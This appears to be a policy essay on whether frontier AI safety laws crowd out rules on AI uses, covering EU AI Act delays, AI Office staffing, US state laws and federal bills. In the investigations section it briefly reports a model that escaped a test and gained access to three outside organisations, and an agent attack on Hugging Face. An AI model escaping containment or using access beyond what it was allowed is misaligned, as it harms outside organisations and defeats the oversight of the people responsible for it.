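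The AI Act requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources. Neither count covers budgets, so the number of countries with a funded authority may be well below the number that have named one. Some governments have given the job to existing regulators. The data protection authorities in Denmark and Malta, for example, will supervise some AI systems. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that many data protection authorities were already short of staff to handle privacy complaints. High-risk AI cases at these authorities will compete with privacy cases for staff, whatever happens to model supervision in Brussels.

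### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Under the original AI Act, the AI Office would gain its enforcement powers over models on August 2, 2026, and the duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, would begin the same day. The office got its powers on time, but legislators postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028.

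At first sight, this looks like good evidence that the EU put frontier supervision ahead of rules on uses. The model rules gained an enforcer, while rejected job applicants lost more than a year of protection. A critic quoted by Euronews (2025) warned that people could be denied loans because of biased AI without knowing it.

The official explanation is that the system for enforcing the high-risk rules wasn't ready. The final amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), state that late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and testing arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected.

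Standards matter because the act's requirements are general. A company that sells hiring software must make it suitably accurate, for instance, but the act doesn't specify which tests to run or what score is good enough. European standards bodies are writing those details. Without them, each company would have to decide for itself and risk a regulator disagreeing later. Delays in setting up national authorities caused another problem, because some systems need an outside test before sale and a country without a notifying authority can't approve anyone to do the testing.

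The model rules didn't depend on either of these. The AI Office had worked with developers and outside experts on a code of practice that explains how to comply, and most leading developers had signed it. The Commission enforces the rules itself, so it didn't have to wait for 27 governments.

Another explanation is that the EU delayed the high-risk rules so that the AI Office could concentrate its limited staff on models. Some evidence supports this. The Commission's proposal listed missing guidance among the problems, and writing that guidance is partly the AI Office's job. In late 2024, when only about 30 people there were working on the act, Voss complained that other tasks were falling behind while a small team worked on the code for models. But the act had always required model developers to comply a year before providers of high-risk systems, so the office had good reason to do that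 work first even with plenty of staff.

The other amendments fit the rationing explanation badly. An office trying to save its staff for models would hardly take on exclusive supervision of chatbots and platform AI at the same time, or plan to redeploy 15 people to do it. National governments fund the national authorities that are behind schedule, so model supervision in Brussels can't have used up their budgets. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) compiled, Ireland backed further consideration of Germany's suggestion to give governments more time to set up their supervisors, and raised the idea of a pause before the Commission took legal action against late governments.

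Business pressure probably mattered too. The Commission presented the amendments as part of a drive to make European companies more competitive and estimated savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million. A New York Times investigation, as summarized in Uuk's newsletter, also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the act. The technology lobby group CCIA welcomed the delay and also wanted looser rules for models, including a higher computing threshold for "systemic risk", so lobbyists were trying to weaken both kinds of rule.

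A shortage of enforcement capacity, mainly in the member states, contributed to the delay. The official reasons are partly self-serving, because the institutions use their own late work to argue for relaxing companies' duties. But those reasons are still a better explanation than the rationing of enforcement capacity for why one set of rules started on time and the other didn't.

The new dates could create a different problem in 2027, when the AI Office may have to check many older models just as companies and national authorities need its advice on high-risk systems. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The high-risk rules for listed uses begin four months later.

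### The expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to demand answers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to September 1 and reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Two units with 71 people had to read the replies.

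In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and to Anthropic about a model that had escaped a test and gained access to three outside organizations. The office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. If it finds that either company broke the act, it can fine that company up to 3 percent of its annual sales.

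The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so it is unclear whether the act covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the act reaches that far. The AI Office's lawyers would need to settle this early, because a mistake could ruin the case after the engineers had spent months on it.

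The engineers would have to reconstruct what the agents did, probably from the companies' logs, and security specialists would have to judge whether the test environments were adequate. The office can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint members of the scientific panel to evaluate it. Outside experts would save the staff some technical work, but the staff would still have to direct them and turn their findings into a legal decision.

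California's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides the attorney general. If each of the two EU investigations occupied ten people full-time, including engineers, together they would take 20 of the 71 enforcement staff, or 28 percent.

Supervision of other models would probably suffer first, because the engineers would come mostly from the AI Safety unit, which also has to evaluate every other developer's models. Applications would be affected through the lawyers, who might have less time for high-risk guidance and for supervising chatbots. A few months' delay in the guidance would do limited harm in early 2027, because the high-risk duties don't begin until December. A delay would matter much more if the investigations were still running that autumn.

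They could easily last that long. Christoph notes that when the Commission began enforcing the DSA in 2023, it opened cases against X, TikTok, Meta and others, but none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year. The DSA team was larger than the AI Office's and included people with years of experience in competition cases.

The AI Office has quicker options. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a developer informally discuss possible problems. Even after opening a case, the Commission can accept a developer's promise to reduce a systemic risk, make it legally binding and close the case. For example, OpenAI might agree to let outside specialists inspect its test environments. This would free the lawyers much sooner than a dispute over a fine, though AI Office staff would still have to check that OpenAI kept its promise.

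## Whether the two kinds of law compete for political attention

A frontier safety law could weaken application-level enforcement at the legislative stage. If legislators spend a session on catastrophic risk, a bill on hiring software may never reach a vote, or may pass without money to enforce it. Buolamwini made a similar complaint in 2023.

### Concern, time and support

Public concern has no fixed limit, so a voter who reads that AI agents broke into another company's computers can worry about that without caring less about biased lending software. But legislators have limited time. Colorado's regular session lasts 120 days, and an hour spent debating one bill on the floor can't be spent on another. Attention is also different from political support, since a bill can get plenty of attention and still fail if powerful groups oppose it. Legislators may also support a law without supporting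 funding to enforce it, as seems to have happened with California's SB 69.

Agenda-setting is political scientists' term for how some issues get official attention and others don't. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, leading theorists of the subject, argue that a legislature can work on many issues at once in its specialist committees, but its leaders and the full chamber can deal with only a few at a time. Most policies therefore change little for years, then change quickly once the leaders and full chamber take up the issue. While they are dealing with it, other issues have to wait.

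Whether this theory predicts competition between AI bills depends on how legislators group them. If a chamber's leaders think that passing a frontier bill has dealt with AI for the year, they won't take up a hiring bill until later. But an alarming incident at a frontier developer could make AI as a whole a priority, and chatbot and hiring bills might then get hearings they would not otherwise have had.

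### Experiments on public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for research participants, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

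One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. Only the third experiment included all three questions. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms.

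| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few results will look meaningful by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After that adjustment, only the increase of 0.18 in Study 1 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2, the only result that favors the distraction argument, narrowly missed the usual threshold. It did not recur in the larger third study, so it was probably due to chance.

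Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But people still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the experiments, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is a stronger conclusion than the experiments can support. Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

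Someone filling in a rating scale can give both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a committee chair has to divide limited time between bills. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, donors and party leaders, and years of news coverage may affect them differently from five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise unresolved. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

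Concern about present harms may even help advocates of frontier laws. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The paper argues that warnings of extinction had not mobilized the public for long. Campaigners for a frontier law would therefore have a reason to talk about chatbots too, although the tests predate the attack on Hugging Face and the public alarm that followed it in 2026.

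### What state legislatures passed

State legislators now spend much more time on AI. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, they introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, puts the 2026 figure above 1,500. The two groups may count differently, but that wouldn't explain most of the growth. A frontier bill can therefore take up legislators' time without leaving less for other AI bills, if that time comes from subjects such as roads or schools.

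Frontier safety bills are a small share of AI legislation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Legislatures had passed 20 of them, and only two of those, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were frontier safety laws. Health care and chatbots were among the most common subjects of the bills that passed.

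The pattern continued in 2026. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The 109 laws included 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Illinois was the only state about to add a full frontier law, and Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York model.

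Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of one kind of application-level law, broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) found that proposals covering many sectors at once had become even rarer. Frontier laws probably did not cause this, because so few legislatures worked on them. If another subject drew attention away, it was more likely chatbots, which were the subject of more than 100 bills introduced in 2026 and are also regulated by application-level laws.

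The states with frontier laws have also been among the most active in regulating uses of AI. In 2025, by Babwah Brennen's count, California and New York were the only states to pass companion-chatbot laws and the only ones to pass frontier laws. Engine reports that in 2026 the New York Senate passed S 1169, which resembles Colorado's original law and would require independent audits of high-risk systems. Colorado, meanwhile, was cutting its own law back, though it had no frontier law competing for attention.

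This is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, but it is weak evidence that frontier laws help application-level laws pass. California and New York are large states that legislate on many subjects, and they might have passed even more application-level laws without the frontier debate. Bill counts also don't measure effort, since one disputed frontier bill could take more of a committee's time than several unopposed chatbot bills.

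### Why Illinois's bill passed easily and Colorado's law shrank

SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. OpenAI had opposed similar bills, but Engine reports that the company now described the approach as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. A company that sells across the country can comply with one set of similar rules much more easily than with many different ones.

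Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination had far more determined opponents. Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* says that AI companies and the state's business community had opposed it bitterly from the start. After talks to revise the law broke down in 2025, Governor Polis, Attorney General Weiser and four other leading Democrats pressed legislators to delay it. In October, Polis appointed an 18-member group to propose changes. The group's format resembled one suggested by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and its meetings were not fully open to the public.

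The group unanimously agreed on a proposal in March 2026, and SB 26-189 followed it closely. Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, sponsored its replacement too. A coalition of labor and progressive groups said it was "cautiously optimistic" about the new bill.

Colorado's legislators worked on the 2024 law in three regular sessions and a special session, so concern about catastrophic risk can hardly have made them neglect it. Most of that attention came from people who wanted to delay or weaken the law, so more attention would not necessarily have saved it.

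The burden on business is a better explanation. The Illinois law puts most of its duties on perhaps five to eight developers, while Colorado's reached employers, lenders, landlords and clinics across the state. The number of businesses affected is only part of the explanation, because a few rich companies can usually organize against a law more easily than thousands of small ones, and AI developers have done so before. But the Colorado companies had an advantage because chambers of commerce already represented them. The largest developers also had little reason to fight the Illinois bill, since most of its duties resembled what they already did or had to do in other states.

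How much each law demands also matters, as the table shows.

| Law or bill | Main duties | Political result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024), frontier | Safeguards against catastrophic harm and the ability to shut a model down | Strong industry opposition; Newsom vetoed it |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026), frontier | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Support from OpenAI and Anthropic; unanimous in the House |
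| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024), application | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, risk programs and impact assessments | Strong business opposition; replaced before it took effect |
| State chatbot laws (2026), application | Mostly warnings and protections against self-harm and sexual content | 14 passed, in states led by both parties |

In both categories, heavy duties ran into trouble, while lighter or narrower ones passed. CSIS found the same among frontier bills, where the most demanding versions failed and those that followed industry practice became law. Even audits, which Illinois requires, had been too controversial for the final versions of the California and New York laws. Colorado's replacement law also fits this explanation. It dropped the 2024 law's exemption for small businesses (Alston & Bird, 2026), but legislators could still pass it, probably because it requires much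 less of each business.

Chatbot laws have another advantage, because a parent whose child has been harmed can explain the problem to a committee in a few minutes, while a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. This gives legislators a reason to favor some application-level laws over others, whether or not they are also working on a frontier law.

Frontier laws may also be easier to pass because of how they are funded. New York and Illinois charge large developers for supervision, so their legislators could vote for it without expecting to take much money from other programs. Legislators have no equally easy way to fund a law that covers thousands of employers.

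### The executive order against state AI laws

Federal pressure also helped weaken Colorado's law. President Trump's December 2025 order, which set up the task force to sue states, targeted AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". According to Alston & Bird, the order named Colorado's 2024 law, which the Justice Department later joined xAI in challenging.

An executive order generally can't cancel a state law. That normally takes an act of Congress, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains in a comparison with American states. The order therefore relies on lawsuits and federal money. It told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws. Congress had already dropped a proposed 10-year ban on state AI legislation in 2025, and Engine reports that an attempt to put similar language into the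 annual defense bill also failed.

The order threatens both kinds of state law, but not equally. It identifies child safety as a subject on which the federal government should not override the states, so a chatbot law that protects children is safer than a law on biased hiring or lending software. A frontier law has no such protection, although Trump's administration has since become more interested in catastrophic risk.

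Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have steered legislators toward protected subjects, but acknowledges that child safety would have attracted attention anyway. The number of states passing AI laws by July 1 fell from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. If the threat to broadband grants were the main reason for the drop, states with larger grants should have been less likely to pass AI laws. States without new AI laws had larger grants on average ($920.9 million compared with $742.2 million), but the difference would reverse if California, which was widely expected to pass an AI law later in the year, were counted among the states with new laws.

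The order provides no money to enforce either kind of state law, and defending those laws in court would occupy some of the states' existing lawyers.

### The White House accord

By September 2026, the Trump administration wanted more from frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces a shift in federal attention to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, he writes, its officials had dismissed warnings about national security and dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws.

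On September 29, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters listed the companies involved as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and said they had also agreed to form internal safety teams.

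The accord favors frontier safety over rules on how AI is used, since none of its commitments would help a rejected job applicant. It could make Illinois's audits easier if companies use the same auditors for both. It could also give companies an argument that further state frontier laws are unnecessary. The companies will presumably pay their own auditors, so the deadline gives public enforcers no new money. A state attorney general cannot sue a company just for breaking a voluntary promise, though misleading customers about keeping it might violate consumer-protection law.

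### Frontier bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering three major frontier proposals. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

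All three would leave stronger state laws in force, unlike earlier versions of the FRONTIER Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. In July, Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER Act. It would have created a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office.

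Those provisions mainly threatened state frontier laws, and states could probably have kept most of their rules on hiring and lending. Overriding the frontier laws might have freed some state lawyers for other cases by moving the work to the federal government. California could have saved some or all of the money Newsom requested for SB 53, but New York and Illinois would have saved less because they would also have lost their fees from developers.

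The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor objected to the June draft. Bullock considered the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

Advocates for the two kinds of law also worked together. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders signed by groups focused on catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and by consumer groups, such as Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media. The signers asked for binding standards for advanced AI and for states to keep the right to go further. Keeping that right would protect application-level laws as well as frontier ones.

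The letter also shows that a shared campaign has to set priorities. Its minimum demands were about frontier AI and the rights of states, while safety requirements for children's chatbots appeared only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". A senator could therefore meet those demands without doing anything new about chatbots.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have adopted the groups' position on state law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Republican Celeste Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Concern about catastrophe has thus risen while support for overriding state laws has weakened, which is good for both kinds of law.

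### Whether Congress would pay for enforcement

None of the three proposals is law, so none has provided funding. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors announced safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties without saying how much the new regulator would cost.

Proposed funding can disappear quickly from one draft to the next. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill dropped this funding, along with the authority to pay technical experts more than normal government rates. The July bill gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have had only limited power to charge fees.

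According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Under Secretary would have written three sets of rules within 180 days, received incident reports and licensed the organizations that check developers' safety work. Without money and staff, the federal office would have faced much the same problem as Colorado's consumer lawyers.

Even the $100 million would only have been an authorization, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. In June, the House Science Committee approved a separate bill to authorize funding for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Neither measure would have paid a state to investigate hiring or lending software.

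| Federal measure | State frontier laws | State application-level laws | New enforcement money |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 executive order | Threatens them | Threatens broad laws such as Colorado's; spares child safety | None for states |
| September 2026 accord | May support them or weaken the case for more | Little direct effect | None apparent |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Leaves stronger laws in force | Little direct effect | None unless Congress passes and funds it |
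| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger laws in force | Little direct effect | None unless Congress passes and funds it |
| SAFE AI Act | Leaves stronger laws in force | Little direct effect | None unless Congress passes and funds it |

### The shortage of time in Congress

The limit on legislators' time is easiest to see in Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. This is close to what agenda-setting theory predicts, since committees could work on many bills at once while the full House had voted on none.

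In the Senate, too, intense concern about advanced AI had produced more bills but no votes on them. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on that bill or two other proposals, one for an AI "kill switch" and one to ban superintelligence.

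Frontier bills could crowd out application-level bills if congressional leaders allow only one vote on AI. A law on hiring software might then wait for years. But leaders could combine several subjects in one bill. The Great American AI Act, for example, would have regulated frontier developers and required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

Congress has not voted on any frontier proposal so far, so none has displaced a vote on an application-level one. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again while competing with other AI business for attention. In the first week of December, both chambers held hearings with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about whether the company's chips had reached China illegally. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings once Democrats take control of Congress.
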